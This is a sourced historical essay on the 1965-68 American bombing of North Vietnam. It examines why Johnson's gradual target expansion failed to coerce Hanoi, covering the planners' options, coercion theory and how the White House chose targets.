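# Gradual Target Expansion in Operation Rolling Thunder and Why It Failed to Coerce North Vietnam

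## What was Operation Rolling Thunder, and what was it meant to achieve?

Operation Rolling Thunder was the sustained American bombing of North Vietnam from 2 March 1965 to the end of October 1968. President Lyndon B. Johnson ordered it to stop North Vietnam from supporting a communist insurgency in South Vietnam, an American ally. The first attacks hit minor military targets far from the main cities, and Johnson expanded the target list slowly. North Vietnam did not give up the war in the South. Kort (2017), in *The Americanization of the Vietnam War, 1963–1968*, observes that historians on both sides of the long debate over the war accept that the campaign failed, though they disagree about why.

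### Two Vietnams and a failing ally

In 1954, after France lost its colonial war in Indochina, the Geneva Accords divided Vietnam at the 17th parallel. The communist Democratic Republic of Vietnam governed the North from Hanoi, and an anti-communist government in Saigon held the South with American support. Elections to reunite the country were due in 1956, but the South's leader, Ngo Dinh Diem, refused to hold them and suppressed the communists there. The insurgents fought the Saigon government as the National Liberation Front, which Americans called the Viet Cong.

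Rolling Thunder tried to end this insurgency by bombing the North, so it matters a good deal how far Hanoi ran it. According to Kort, men from the North already formed the base of the Viet Cong's armed forces by 1963, and regular North Vietnamese units followed in 1964 down the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of routes through Laos. *The Air Wars in Vietnam* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press history, gives more weight to southern grievances, reporting that many insurgents fought because the Saigon government was corrupt and mistreated people. It also reports that as late as August 1967, only 55,000 of some 300,000 communist soldiers in the South were North Vietnamese troops. The two accounts can both be right about who fought, but they disagree about whether the southern insurgents could have carried on without Hanoi.

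By early 1965 South Vietnam was losing the war. Army officers had overthrown and killed President Diem in November 1963, and the country went through seven governments in 1964. *USAF Plans and Operations in Southeast Asia, 1965*, an official Air Force history (Van Staaveren, 1966), put South Vietnam's forces at about 510,000 men, against at most 35,000 hard-core guerrillas and 80,000 irregulars. But defeats and desertions had badly weakened those forces. At Binh Gia, around the New Year, the Viet Cong nearly destroyed two battalions of South Vietnamese marines. On 27 January General Nguyen Khanh removed the civilian prime minister, and parts of the air force stood by for the next coup instead of flying against the enemy.

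President Johnson's civilian advisers included Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, John McNaughton, McNamara's assistant secretary for international security affairs, and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser. Bundy's brother William ran Far Eastern affairs at the State Department, where Walt Rostow headed policy planning until he replaced McGeorge Bundy in 1966. Maxwell Taylor, a retired general, was ambassador in Saigon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were the heads of the armed services and the president's senior military advisers. Admiral U. S. Grant Sharp commanded American forces in the Pacific from Honolulu and controlled the bombing operations. In Hanoi, Ho Chi Minh was president, Le Duan led the Communist Party, and Pham Van Dong was premier.

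### From reprisal to campaign

A plan to bomb North Vietnam existed before the crisis that triggered the bombing. In November 1964 a working group under William Bundy recommended military pressure in two phases: about thirty days of limited action, mostly in Laos, then air strikes on the North that would grow over two to six months. Johnson approved the plan conditionally on 1 December. He held back the second phase because he wanted a steadier government in Saigon first, but none appeared.

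At two in the morning on 7 February 1965, Viet Cong guerrillas attacked an American barracks at Pleiku, in the central highlands, and a nearby helicopter base, killing nine Americans. Within fourteen hours, 49 Navy jets bombed a North Vietnamese barracks at Dong Hoi, just north of the border. Three days later the Viet Cong blew up American quarters at Qui Nhon, and the United States responded with a second, larger raid.

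The White House changed its justification for bombing between those two raids, according to *The Rolling Thunder Program Begins*, a volume of the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war. It had presented the first raid as a reprisal, but it tied the second to "continued acts of aggression" in general rather than to Qui Nhon alone. This left Washington free to bomb at its own pace without waiting for another attack. Officials made the change deliberately and wanted it to attract as little notice as possible.

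Johnson made the decision on 13 February. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Vietnam*, which went to Taylor that day, described "measured and limited air action" with the South Vietnamese against military targets south of the 19th parallel, perhaps once or twice a week, with two or three targets each time. Then nothing happened for more than two weeks. A failed coup in Saigon, the fall of Khanh and a British-Soviet diplomatic approach held up one strike after another, and bad weather stopped the one set for 26 February. The first mission actually flown, on 2 March, therefore carried the number five. In it 104 American aircraft hit an ammunition depot at Xom Bang, and 19 South Vietnamese aircraft hit a naval base at Quang Khe. (The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Rolling Thunder*, a short fact sheet, dates the start to 24 February, but the Pentagon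 Papers chronology has no strike before 2 March.)

### How big it was

The sources nearly agree on the number of sorties, or flights by a single aircraft. *Rolling Thunder* (Cox, 2018), a summary by the director of the Navy's history office, counts 152,399 attack sorties by Navy and Marine aircraft and 153,784 by the Air Force, for a total of 306,183. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rolling Thunder* (2005) counts 304,000 sorties by fighters and 2,380 by B-52 heavy bombers, for a total of about 306,400.

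The tonnage is less certain. Cox gives 864,000 tons of bombs and missiles, more than the 653,000 tons of conventional bombs that American forces dropped in the Korean War. Other sources give a much lower figure of about 643,000 tons, including *Johnson approves Operation Rolling Thunder*, a post on RallyPoint, a website for service members. Kort puts the total for North Vietnam over the entire war at about 880,000 tons. Kort's total and Cox's figure can hardly both be right, because that would leave only 16,000 tons for all the other raids, including the heavy bombing of 1972. *The Air Wars in Vietnam* gives a round million tons for 1964 to 1973, which is consistent with either figure for Rolling Thunder.

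The same chapter puts aircraft losses at 921 over the three and a half years, including 326 in 1967. *Operation ROLLING THUNDER Begins the Sustained Bombing of North Vietnam*, from the American government's Vietnam War Commemoration, puts them at "almost 1,000", with nearly as many airmen dead, missing or captured. Estimates of North Vietnamese civilian deaths run to tens of thousands; the Cambridge chapter uses 52,000.

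### Coercion and three ways of attempting it

The bombing had a limited purpose. In June 1964 Johnson's government had sent a Canadian diplomat, Blair Seaborn, to explain American aims to Pham Van Dong. *Pentagon Papers Part VI C 1* records his message that Washington meant to confine North Vietnam to the territory the Geneva Accords had given it and was not proposing to overthrow the government in Hanoi. The bombing could therefore succeed only if that government decided to change its policy.

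That makes the campaign a case of coercion, which means using threats or limited force to make an opponent choose to change its behaviour while it could still resist. Bombers ordered to stay south of the 19th parallel could succeed only if North Vietnam made that choice, whereas an army occupying its capital would not have depended on it.

Bombing can influence an opponent's decisions through punishment, risk or denial. A punishment strategy inflicts pain on a population or economy until the leadership concedes. For example, bombers might burn a city's housing district by district until the government asks for terms. A risk strategy raises the expected danger of future damage, so that what has not yet been hit matters more than what has. Bombers might destroy one warehouse on the edge of a port to make the government fear losing the rest. A denial strategy makes the opponent's military plan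 unworkable, so that its leaders no longer expect resistance to succeed. If an army needs six bridges to supply its offensive and bombers keep all six down, its leaders may call off the offensive regardless of how much pain they could have borne.

These strategies conflict over which targets to bomb. A risk strategy requires leaving valuable targets standing, because an attacker can't threaten to destroy a port it has already destroyed. Denial requires hitting whatever the enemy's army depends on, preferably before the enemy can move it. An air campaign with several aims therefore has to rank them, and Johnson's advisers disagreed on the ranking from the start.

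### Four aims in a changing order

The working group of November 1964 had wanted to signal American resolve, lift morale in Saigon and hurt the North, hoping this would strengthen the American bargaining position. Its reasoning closely matched a risk strategy. The group aimed to weaken Hanoi's will to continue rather than its ability to, and relied at least as much on the prospect of greater pressure as on the damage done.

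McGeorge Bundy wanted to bomb the North largely for the effect it would have in the South. He was in South Vietnam when the Viet Cong attacked Pleiku, and in *The Situation in Vietnam*, the memorandum he brought back for Johnson, he predicted defeat within a year or so without new American action. His "overriding reason" for recommending sustained reprisals was to counter a widespread belief that the United States lacked the will to stay the course.

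Taylor supported the same raids for a different reason. On 12 February he ranked his objectives: to affect Hanoi's will, to bolster Saigon's morale, and to do physical damage that would reduce the North's ability to support the Viet Cong. Sharp wanted Washington to replace the word "reprisals" with "pressures" and to avoid early talks. The Joint Chiefs thought the scheme too mild, and throughout the war they argued for a sudden, heavy attack.

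Within weeks, the third item on Taylor's list became a higher priority: interdiction, or cutting the roads, railways and bridges that carried men and supplies south. Hanoi showed no sign of giving way in March, and on 27 March the Joint Chiefs proposed a twelve-week interdiction programme. Neither McNamara nor Johnson would approve so many weeks in advance, but from early April the strikes shifted to bridges and ferries. At a conference in Honolulu on 20 April, McNamara, Taylor, Sharp and others agreed to hold the bombing at roughly its existing level and put more effort into the ground war. They aimed to break the enemy's will "by denying them victory", a denial strategy that relied mainly on American and South Vietnamese troops. McNamara then used maps and charts to explain to the press that interdiction was now the purpose of the bombing.

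The older aim remained. The Air Force fact sheet describes the bombing at the end of 1965 as both hurting the flow of supplies and warning Hanoi of worse. Punishment was a smaller element. Secretary of State Dean Rusk used the word in a speech in April 1965, and Rostow had proposed knocking out the electric power grid to halt the North's urban industry. But according to *The Air Wars in Vietnam*, none of Johnson's advisers urged attacks on the population or its food.

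McNamara later made the aims of the bombing sound more consistent than they had been. Van Staaveren (1968), in *USAF Plans and Operations, The Air Campaign Against North Vietnam, 1966*, reports his three official purposes: to raise South Vietnamese morale, to reduce infiltration and make it more costly, and to force the communists at some point to negotiate. In January 1966 McNamara told a House subcommittee that these had always been the objectives, and that bombing could never have brought Hanoi to talks without military action in the South to prove that the North could not win there. Records from early 1965 do not fit this account well. The Pentagon Papers volume describes a hope that "a quite modest bombing effort would be sufficient", and in February the intelligence agencies judged that sustained attacks would probably lead Hanoi to seek a respite.

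### What Hanoi would have had to do

The United States demanded a lot of North Vietnam. In the telegram of 13 February, the State Department told Taylor that bombing would continue, regardless of any talks, until North Vietnam ended infiltration and all support for the insurgency, and stopped "the activity they are directing in the south". The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Vietnam to the Department of State* contains fuller terms that Taylor had already drafted. These required Hanoi to return to strictly observing the 1954 accords and a 1962 agreement on the neutrality of Laos. In practice, Hanoi had to stop sending men and arms, withdraw its forces from Laos, and end the Viet Cong's armed insurgency.

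In exchange, but only once it was satisfied that Hanoi was complying, the United States would go back to the 1954 limits on its military personnel in the South. It and Saigon would jointly promise not to use force against the North. Saigon would open trade talks, let Viet Cong fighters go north without their weapons, and grant an amnesty to those who laid down their arms and stayed.

Success meant that Hanoi stopped its part in the war and got the Viet Cong to stop theirs, leaving the independent, stable, non-communist South Vietnam that Johnson wanted. By that standard, bringing North Vietnam to negotiations would not have been enough. Nor would reducing the number of trucks heading south, though that would have served the interdiction aim. American officials had not fully settled on this standard. One State Department paper raised the question of whether the United States could stop bombing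 in return for an end to infiltration alone, if the Viet Cong remained free to keep attacking.

The last part of the demand assumed that Hanoi controlled the insurgency. If the Cambridge chapter is right that the southern insurgents did not depend on Hanoi for supplies or direction, Johnson might not have got the South Vietnam he wanted even if North Vietnam had given in completely. If Kort is right about the northern core of the Viet Cong, Hanoi had much more to concede, but less reason to concede it because its side was winning. The Pentagon Papers volume judges that, to Hanoi, the American terms amounted to a demand for surrender. On 8 April Pham Van Dong answered with four points, which required the Americans to leave, the South to settle its affairs according to the Viet Cong's programme, and the Vietnamese to reunite their country without foreign interference.

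## Why did Washington choose gradual pressure?

By late 1964 nearly all of Johnson's advisers agreed that the United States would probably have to use force against North Vietnam, but they disagreed about how fast to apply it. Most of the civilians favoured graduated pressure, which meant starting with small attacks and increasing them in steps, with time between steps for the opponent to give in. The Joint Chiefs came to favour a short, heavy attack.

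### The 94-target list

The Joint Chiefs initially had no agreed position. *Chairmen in Crisis*, an official history (Poole and Andrade, 2013), reports that in March 1964 they told McNamara an attack could come as "a sudden blow for shock effect" or in ascending order of severity. Taylor, then their chairman, admitted that they had not settled on either. A month later, General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force and General Wallace Greene of the Marines wanted to widen the war at once, while Taylor and the heads of the Army and Navy opposed them. Taylor also had some control over what McNamara saw. At the end of May, he withdrew a paper by the Chiefs from McNamara's office because it "did not entirely conform to my views" (Taylor, 1964, *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Taylor)*).

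Meanwhile a group working for the Chiefs was sifting 451 possible targets in North Vietnam. Kamps (2001) reports in *The JCS 94-Target List* that the group had drafted a list of 99 by 22 May. On 24 August the Chiefs sent McNamara a revised list of 94. This became known as the 94-target list and was the starting point for later disputes over what to bomb.

The May draft ranked its targets by how soon their loss would affect the war in the South. The top 30 were airfields, barracks, headquarters, roads and dumps, mostly near the borders with Laos and South Vietnam. Another 61, including ports, bridges, rail yards and storage depots, were further away. The last eight were industrial sites, including an iron and steel plant, a chemical plant and a power station.

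The draft soon proved useful. In August, after clashes between American destroyers and North Vietnamese patrol boats in the Gulf of Tonkin, Washington ordered air strikes on less than six hours' notice. The New York Times, reporting on the Pentagon Papers, attributed this speed to the target list drawn up in May. Congress then passed the Tonkin Gulf Resolution, which gave Johnson broad authority to use force in the region.

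Historians disagree about what kind of campaign the list implied. In *Rolling Thunder 1965*, Drew (1986) holds that American air doctrine assumed that the enemy was industrial and that its ability to fight had to be destroyed, and that neither assumption fitted Vietnam. He described the Chiefs' plan as the Second World War bombing of Europe moved to North Vietnam. Kamps, defending the Chiefs, replies that they gave industry the lowest priority and mainly wanted to paralyse the North's supply system. The May draft supports Kamps on this point, since about nine in ten of its targets were not industrial.

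The Chiefs had a practical reason for haste. In September 1964 North Vietnam had about 1,400 anti-aircraft guns but only four radars to direct their fire. It had no surface-to-air missile sites, and by the end of the year it had just 34 fighters. A heavy attack then would have met much weaker defences than a later one, though this does not show that it would have changed Hanoi's policy.

### The options of November 1964

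On 1 November 1964 the Viet Cong shelled the American air base at Bien Hoa, killing four Americans and destroying five bombers. The Joint Chiefs proposed a night attack by B-52s on Phuc Yen, the jet airfield outside Hanoi, followed at dawn by strikes with other aircraft on more airfields and the fuel stores around Hanoi and Haiphong. Johnson, two days from an election, did not retaliate but set up the working group under William Bundy. Much of *Military Pressures Against NVN*, the Pentagon Papers volume on late 1964, covers the group's debates.

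The group offered three options:

- **Option A** continued existing policy, with reprisals for major Viet Cong attacks and no negotiations unless Hanoi accepted American terms beforehand.
- **Option B** added increasingly heavy bombing of the North, "at a fairly rapid pace and without interruption", until Hanoi stopped supporting the war. McNaughton's term for this kind of programme was a "full squeeze".
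- **Option C** was the slow squeeze. American aircraft would strike infiltration routes in Laos, then in North Vietnam, and then other targets, while Washington told Hanoi it was willing to talk. The strikes would stop when talks began, but the threat to resume them would remain.

Option B was supposed to represent the military's view, but the Joint Chiefs disowned it. They wanted a programme with "major military and psychological impact from the outset", which Johnson could still suspend if Hanoi gave way. They also described a second-best plan that was itself gradual, provided Johnson decided in advance to carry it as far as necessary. They disliked Option C mostly because it included no such decision. They also complained of its "uncertain pace" and warned that it would encourage the enemy to build up forces. So the dispute was partly about speed and partly about whether to commit to the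 whole campaign before starting it.

The working group preferred C. It thought B had the best chance of getting everything Washington wanted but carried a considerably higher risk of war with North Vietnam and perhaps China. When senior officials met on 24 November, most doubted that B had the better chance. They also disagreed about the risks. General Earle Wheeler, who had succeeded Taylor as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought a fast campaign was less likely to lead to a major war before it succeeded, and McNamara thought the opposite. McNamara, Rusk, McNaughton and both Bundys leaned towards C, while Wheeler wanted B.

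By this time the options had grown alike. Option A now included some light strikes on the North, and C had a tougher negotiating position. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner in the group, warned that the stiffened C differed little from B and might convince Hanoi that the offer to talk was insincere. Taylor, back from Saigon, proposed an extended A followed by the opening stages of C, and this became the two-phase plan that the president conditionally approved on 1 December. The Pentagon Papers conclude that so much compromise had left the president without a real choice, since every option he saw increased the pressure on the North. According to Poole and Andrade, Wheeler told the other Chiefs afterwards that nobody had disagreed with their paper "except to the course of action recommended".

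### How the threat was meant to work

The slow squeeze was a risk strategy that held North Vietnam's industry hostage. North Vietnam had a few modern plants and a transport system that bombers could easily reach, and the working group believed the country's leaders were "acutely and nervously aware" of this. As long as American aircraft spared the most valuable targets around Hanoi and Haiphong, North Vietnam would still have them to lose.

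The bombing would begin in the far south of North Vietnam, against a minor target, mainly to show that Washington was willing to attack. A later strike further north, or on a more important kind of target, would suggest that the factories and the port were next. After each step the Americans would wait, giving Hanoi time to avoid the next one by cutting its support for the Viet Cong. The bombing would ease and the factories would survive if Hanoi did so; otherwise the Americans would escalate again.

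American officials described the scheme in nearly these terms. According to *The Rolling Thunder Program Begins*, they agreed at the Honolulu conference of April 1965 that bombers should not "kill the hostage", meaning the prized targets around Hanoi that Washington had closed to bombing. That summer McNamara was still advising that the bombing should "emphasize the threat", according to another volume of the Pentagon Papers, and he was willing to mine North Vietnam's harbours only as a "severe reprisal".

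Gradual pressure depended on Hanoi valuing its industry too much to risk losing it, and the planners doubted this from the start. The working group noted that the North's economy was overwhelmingly agricultural and largely decentralised, so attacks on industry would probably not cause unmanageable problems of control. Kamps recounts that the Chiefs' target planners thought the regime had some stake in its factories as showcases but did not consider them critical.

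Hanoi also had to read the signal correctly. The working group expected North Vietnam's leaders to ask whether the Americans were determined to keep escalating or only wanted a better negotiating position. It did not try to predict their answer, and it thought each side would struggle to understand the other's intentions, especially as the fighting grew. In the first trial, American aircraft began attacking routes in Laos in December 1964, flying two four-aircraft missions a week. North Vietnam apparently did not distinguish these raids from those of the Laotian air force until well into January.

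Rostow complained to McNamara that the planners were giving too much thought to damage in the North and too little to the signal they wanted to send. He proposed a first attack "as limited and unsanguinary as possible", supported by American ground troops in the South, a naval blockade and a public commitment by the president. Admiral Mustin, who represented the Joint Chiefs in the working group, preferred to attack the North's capabilities. If bombing reduced supplies below the minimum the Viet Cong needed, Hanoi's beliefs about American resolve would matter less. That was closer to a denial strategy, though Mustin too spoke of a "progressively increasing squeeze".

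### Bundy's sustained reprisal

In February 1965, McGeorge Bundy recommended a variant of this approach in an annex to the memorandum he brought back from Saigon, published in part as *Excerpts from McGeorge Bundy's Memo to President Johnson, February 7, 1965*. The United States would bomb continuously instead of answering each spectacular Viet Cong attack with a raid, and would justify the bombing by the whole campaign of violence in the South. It might publish weekly lists of Viet Cong "outrages" to explain the raids. Bundy argued that one-for-one reprisals would let the communists escape punishment by giving up only their most dramatic attacks.

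His plan tied the bombing to the enemy's conduct more closely than Option C did. The level of attack was to rise and fall "rapidly and visibly" with the level of Viet Cong violence. Hanoi would see that restraint was rewarded, and would always face "a prospect of worse to come". But the plan assumed that Washington could measure the violence in the South, that Hanoi could reduce it, and that both would recognise a change.

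Bundy guessed that the odds of success were "somewhere between 25% and 75%", and thought the policy worthwhile even if it failed, because it would answer the charge that the United States had not done all it could. He expected significant losses of aircraft and, eventually, a costly campaign against the North's air defences.

In December Johnson had made the second phase conditional on a better government in Saigon. In his covering memorandum, *The Situation in Vietnam*, Bundy told him that for the reprisals to begin, the government "need be no stronger than it is today". The bombing was supposed to encourage the South Vietnamese to form a stable government, so Bundy was treating Johnson's condition as one of the policy's expected results.

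### Schelling and the planners

Thomas Schelling, an economist at Harvard, wrote the best-known account of this kind of coercion. In *Arms and Influence* (1966) he distinguished taking what one wants by brute force from making an opponent hand it over. He argued that the ability to hurt people gives a state bargaining power, and that it works best when the state holds it in reserve. Giving in cannot undo damage already done, but an opponent may be persuaded if it expects more damage and believes that compliance will prevent it.

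Schelling also explained why such a threat is hard to use. He distinguished deterrence, which aims to stop an opponent from starting something, from "compellence", which aims to make the opponent act. A deterrent threat can stay in place indefinitely, but a compellent threat usually requires the attacker to start doing harm and continue until the opponent complies. It also needs a deadline that gives the opponent enough time to comply, but not so much that it has no need to. Rolling Thunder inflicted harm and included pauses in the bombing, but it set no deadline.

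Schelling's influence on the planners is disputed. His book came out a year after the bombing started, so any influence on the decision must have come from his earlier writing and his personal contacts. The closest link was McNaughton, a friend from Harvard. According to Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), McNaughton consulted Schelling in 1964 about a bombing campaign. The two men looked for something the United States could ask Hanoi to stop doing, that Hanoi could stop quickly, and that Washington could see had stopped, but they found no good answer. Schelling concluded that the bombing should last no more than about three weeks, because if it had not worked by then, it was not going to.

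The political scientist Robert Pape called the civilians' approach the "lenient Schelling" strategy. It does resemble Schelling's theory, but officials could have arrived at it without him. Rostow cited the Berlin and Cuban missile crises, in which American leaders thought firmness and controlled pressure had made Moscow back down. If Kaplan's story is accurate, Schelling was a source of the general theory but also an early sceptic about applying it to Vietnam.

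### The value of resisting

Pape put the opponent's choice into a formula in *Bombing to Win* (1996):

R = B·p(B) − C·p(C)

R is the value of continuing to resist. B is the benefit the target state hopes to gain or keep by resisting, and p(B) is the probability that resistance will secure it. C is the potential cost of resisting, and p(C) is the probability of suffering that cost. According to Pape, the target concedes when R falls below zero.

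Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government values victory at 100 and thinks it has a 0.7 chance of winning. After some minor raids, it sees a 0.3 chance of losing industry worth 60. The value of resisting is 100 × 0.7 − 60 × 0.3, or 52. The attacker then bombs closer to the cities, and the government raises its estimate of the chance of losing the industry to 0.9. Resisting is now worth 70 − 54, or 16. The government almost fully believes the threat but still prefers to fight.

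No increase in the danger would make the government concede in this example. Even if it were certain of losing all its industry, resistance would still be worth 70 − 60, or 10. The attacker would have to threaten something more valuable or lower the government's chance of victory. With the danger at 0.9, the government would concede only if it put its chance of winning below 0.54. A denial strategy tries to lower that estimate, which is why the state of the war in the South mattered so much to the bombing of the North.

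The attacker's threat can weaken over time. Suppose the government uses the pauses between raids to disperse its machinery and stores, cutting its potential loss, C, from 60 to 40. With the danger still at 0.9, resistance is worth 70 − (0.9 × 40), or 34, more than twice as much as before. The attacker also reduces C whenever it destroys some of the targets it holds hostage, because the government can no longer save them by giving in. A risk strategy therefore has to increase the government's fear of loss faster than bombing and dispersal reduce what it has left to lose.

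The formula shows how much the planners were assuming when they expected Hanoi's fear of future bombing to outweigh a victory that seemed near. Nobody in Washington knew Hanoi's values for these terms. Different values would produce a concession, so the formula does not show that Rolling Thunder was bound to fail.

### Why not go faster?

Several reasons for restraint had little to do with the theory of coercion. The most important was the risk that China would intervene. In late 1950, after Washington had discounted its warnings, China sent a large army into Korea and drove back the American forces advancing towards its border. Johnson told the Joint Chiefs in March 1964 that he wanted to keep Hanoi off balance without getting into a war on the scale of Korea, and LeMay and Greene answered that they foresaw a "Korean-type operation".

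An early draft by the working group warned that committing to do whatever was needed to hold South Vietnam could lead to a ground war like the one in Korea, and "possibly even the use of nuclear weapons at some point". Mustin objected that the United States did not have to defeat North Vietnam, let alone China, to make Hanoi stop supporting the insurgency.

Many soldiers thought the fear of Chinese or Soviet intervention was excessive. Drew notes that General William Westmoreland, the American commander in South Vietnam, later called it a phobia. The working group gave them some support, since it had estimated that either country was very unlikely to intervene if the United States began applying pressure. But this estimate applied to the start of a campaign, and the group expected the danger to grow as the attacks did. Johnson could reasonably believe that a Chinese attack was unlikely and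 still refuse to risk one because of what it might lead to.

The working group expected the Soviet Union to play a minor role, and officials hoped it might even restrain Hanoi. *The Rolling Thunder Program Begins* records that in early February 1965 the Navy cancelled a patrol off the North Vietnamese coast to avoid provoking anyone while the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was visiting Hanoi. But the Viet Cong attacked Pleiku at the beginning of the visit, so the first American raid took place while Kosygin was still in the country.

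Johnson had told the Chiefs that basic decisions must wait until after the November election. He then wanted to protect the Great Society, his programme of social reform. Kort, drawing on the historian H. R. McMaster, argues that these domestic priorities dictated military policy and that Johnson was prepared to commit only enough force to avoid losing. Johnson's decisions fit this account, but the fear of a wider war would have given him reason to limit force even without a domestic programme to protect.

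Johnson was also cautious about what he said in public. Bundy and his staff drafted a speech to announce the new policy, but Johnson never gave it. On 16 February, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* (1965), Bundy wrote that he had been confusing two questions, how firmly Johnson had decided to continue the bombing and whether it was wise to say so publicly. Those who favoured the bombing saw the choice to continue as "a major watershed decision". Johnson's wish to give Americans as little notice as possible that the attacks had begun was a handicap, since his strategy depended on convincing Hanoi that they would grow.

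Allied opinion was another argument against a rapid campaign. The working group feared that Option B would bring sharp condemnation and damage the American position in NATO unless it succeeded early and completely. It also thought that such rapid bombing would be hard to justify under the Tonkin Gulf Resolution. The planners worried, too, that heavy bombing would create international pressure to negotiate before the United States had improved its bargaining position.

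Gradual pressure let Johnson put off choosing between these risks and the loss of South Vietnam. Option C was described as letting him decide at any time "to proceed or not, to escalate or not". This flexibility appealed to Johnson, who did not know how the war would go, but it also gave Hanoi reason to hope he would stop.

### Warnings before the bombing

The planners had plenty of warning that the strategy might fail. The intelligence officers in the working group judged that the Viet Cong's basic strength came from within South Vietnam, and that even a badly damaged North could go on supporting them at a lower level. They thought Hanoi expected to outlast the Americans. After Mustin objected that they were too negative, the officers gave more weight to the military effects of bombing, but they still doubted that the damage would do much to change Hanoi's mind.

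In the group's view, the main drawback of going slowly was that Option C would tend to "stretch out" the confrontation and give North Vietnam time to improve its air defences. Wheeler similarly warned the senior officials that small early strikes might mean higher American losses in the long run.

The Joint Chiefs' war-gaming staff had tested the idea in two exercises, SIGMA I in April 1964 and SIGMA II in September, which McMaster describes in *Dereliction of Duty* (1997). Officials and officers played the governments involved, and McGeorge Bundy and LeMay were among the participants in September. In both games, the team playing Hanoi responded to American pressure by sending more help to the Viet Cong, and bombing did not make it give up. Americans played the North Vietnamese, so the games were poor evidence of what Hanoi would do, but they did show that well-informed people in Washington,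 asked to put themselves in Hanoi's position, could easily see reasons to keep fighting.

George Ball, the under secretary of state, was the most persistent dissenter among the senior civilians. In October 1964 he wrote a long memorandum to Rusk, McNamara and McGeorge Bundy. He argued that North Vietnam would probably answer bombing by sending more troops south, because it had plenty of soldiers, and that the United States could not count on controlling the escalation. Johnson did not see the memorandum until early 1965. At the meeting on 24 November, Ball asked whether bombing the North would directly improve the situation in the South, and McNamara replied that it would not unless it reduced infiltration. In case the Saigon government collapsed, Ball also drafted a plan for Britain to approach the Soviet Union and for an international conference to reach a compromise settlement.

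His colleagues had little faith in the alternative they chose. In January William Bundy claimed only that attacking the North had "some faint hope" of improving matters in Vietnam, and that it would leave the United States better placed to defend Thailand if the South fell. The Pentagon Papers give two explanations for why Washington used such limited force to pursue such a large goal. One is that some officials believed carefully measured force would produce a predictable response from Hanoi. The other is that Washington had run out of other ideas, and bombing would at least "make it look like we tried".

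## Who chose the targets, and which places were off limits?

Johnson kept decisions about what to bomb at each step, and what to spare, in Washington. Commanders in the Pacific proposed targets, officers and civilians at several levels reviewed them, and the president approved or refused the most important ones over lunch. He also barred most bombing around Hanoi and Haiphong and in a strip along the Chinese border. But he directly controlled only a small share of the missions. Most crews flew armed reconnaissance, following set routes and attacking the vehicles, boats and similar targets they found, within fixed limits.

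### From the Pacific to the White House

W. Hays Parks's *Rolling Thunder and the Law of War* traces the usual path of a target. Parks was a law-of-war expert who worked for the Army and a severe critic of Johnson and McNamara.

Target proposals began with the two commands that flew most of the missions, Seventh Air Force and Task Force 77, the Navy's carriers off the coast. They coordinated their lists and sent them through their own headquarters to Admiral Sharp in Honolulu, who reviewed them separately and forwarded the result to the Joint Chiefs. The Chiefs weighed the political consequences of each attack, justified the target's military value and set priorities. They often left out targets they expected Johnson to refuse, to give more emphasis to others that were equally important. McNamara later used this habit against them. When senators asked in August 1967 why Phuc Yen, the main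 jet airfield, had still not been bombed, he pointed out that the Chiefs had not always asked to attack it.

McNamara gave the list to McNaughton's office of International Security Affairs, which could change it substantially. According to Parks, the officers had judged each target as part of a system, but the civilians judged it alone and compared it with American industry. For example, one North Vietnamese factory made 11,000 tyres a year for the 15,000 trucks on the supply routes. The officers wanted to bomb it because the North had few tyres in reserve. McNaughton's staff played the factory down because that output was only thirty tyres a day, less than any American manufacturer's. The factory may well have mattered, but it made less than one tyre per truck per year, so the trucks almost certainly used tyres from other sources too.

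Civilian officials also raised the estimates of civilian deaths and American losses, without consulting military experts or letting the Chiefs reply. The estimates of civilian deaths differed partly because the Chiefs estimated only the deaths around a target, while McNaughton's staff added the people who worked inside it.

The State Department then checked that the attacks would not interfere with any peace initiative and that the list suited Johnson's wish to induce a settlement rather than force one. Rusk and McNamara discussed the list before it went to the White House.

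### The Tuesday lunch

Johnson met his main advisers for lunch, usually on Tuesdays. Ben Read, who headed the State Department's executive secretariat, described the meeting in the National Security Archive's *The Tuesday Lunch* (1967). The lunch lasted about two hours and was sometimes held twice a week, and a good share of the government's non-emergency foreign policy decisions were made there. Rusk, McNamara, Rostow and the press secretary, George Christian, attended regularly. Richard Helms, the CIA director, came sometimes.

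By Parks's count, General Wheeler, the president's senior military adviser by law, attended an average of only three lunches a quarter. Ricky Drake, an Air Force major, found in his thesis *The Rules of Defeat* (1992) that no officer attended regularly until late 1967. Johnson therefore usually discussed targets without a serving officer present for most of the campaign. This had changed by 1968, when the Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting* lists Wheeler at one lunch with Helms, the retired General Taylor and Supreme Court Justice Abe Fortas.

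The target file that reached the lunch was a single sheet of paper. According to Parks, it covered four things:

- the military advantage of striking the target
- the risk to American aircraft and pilots
- the number of civilians likely to be killed or hurt
- the danger to people from other countries, such as Soviet technicians or ships' crews

Each guest graded the target on these four points, and the group averaged the grades. Johnson looked at the averages and made the choice himself. Two of the four points concerned harm that Washington wanted to avoid on the ground, and a third concerned American losses. None of the four covered how Hanoi might respond to losing the target or to the fear of losing it.

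It is hard to check how closely the lunches followed this procedure in the first two years. According to the LBJ Presidential Library (2025), Tom Johnson, soon to become deputy press secretary, began taking regular notes at White House meetings only in July 1967. His collection covers some 45 Tuesday lunches but has five sets of notes on meetings of any kind from the preceding year. Some earlier records are very thin. For a meeting between President Johnson, McNamara, Ball and McGeorge Bundy on 7 October 1965, the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* cites the president's diary and an agenda. Rolling Thunder was on that agenda, but the Defense Department had told the State Department that it would not be discussed.

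### What else Washington fixed

Besides approving targets, the White House could set the number of aircraft, the date and time, the routes in and out, the weapons, and whether crews could attack again if they missed. When Johnson approved attacks on the fuel stores at Hanoi and Haiphong in June 1966, he attached a long list of conditions. Commanders had to wait for clear skies, use experienced pilots where possible, and choose a single line of approach that avoided populated areas. They could attack the missile and gun sites defending the fuel only if those sites were outside populated areas. The single approach kept stray bombs away from houses, but it meant the gunners had to watch only one direction.

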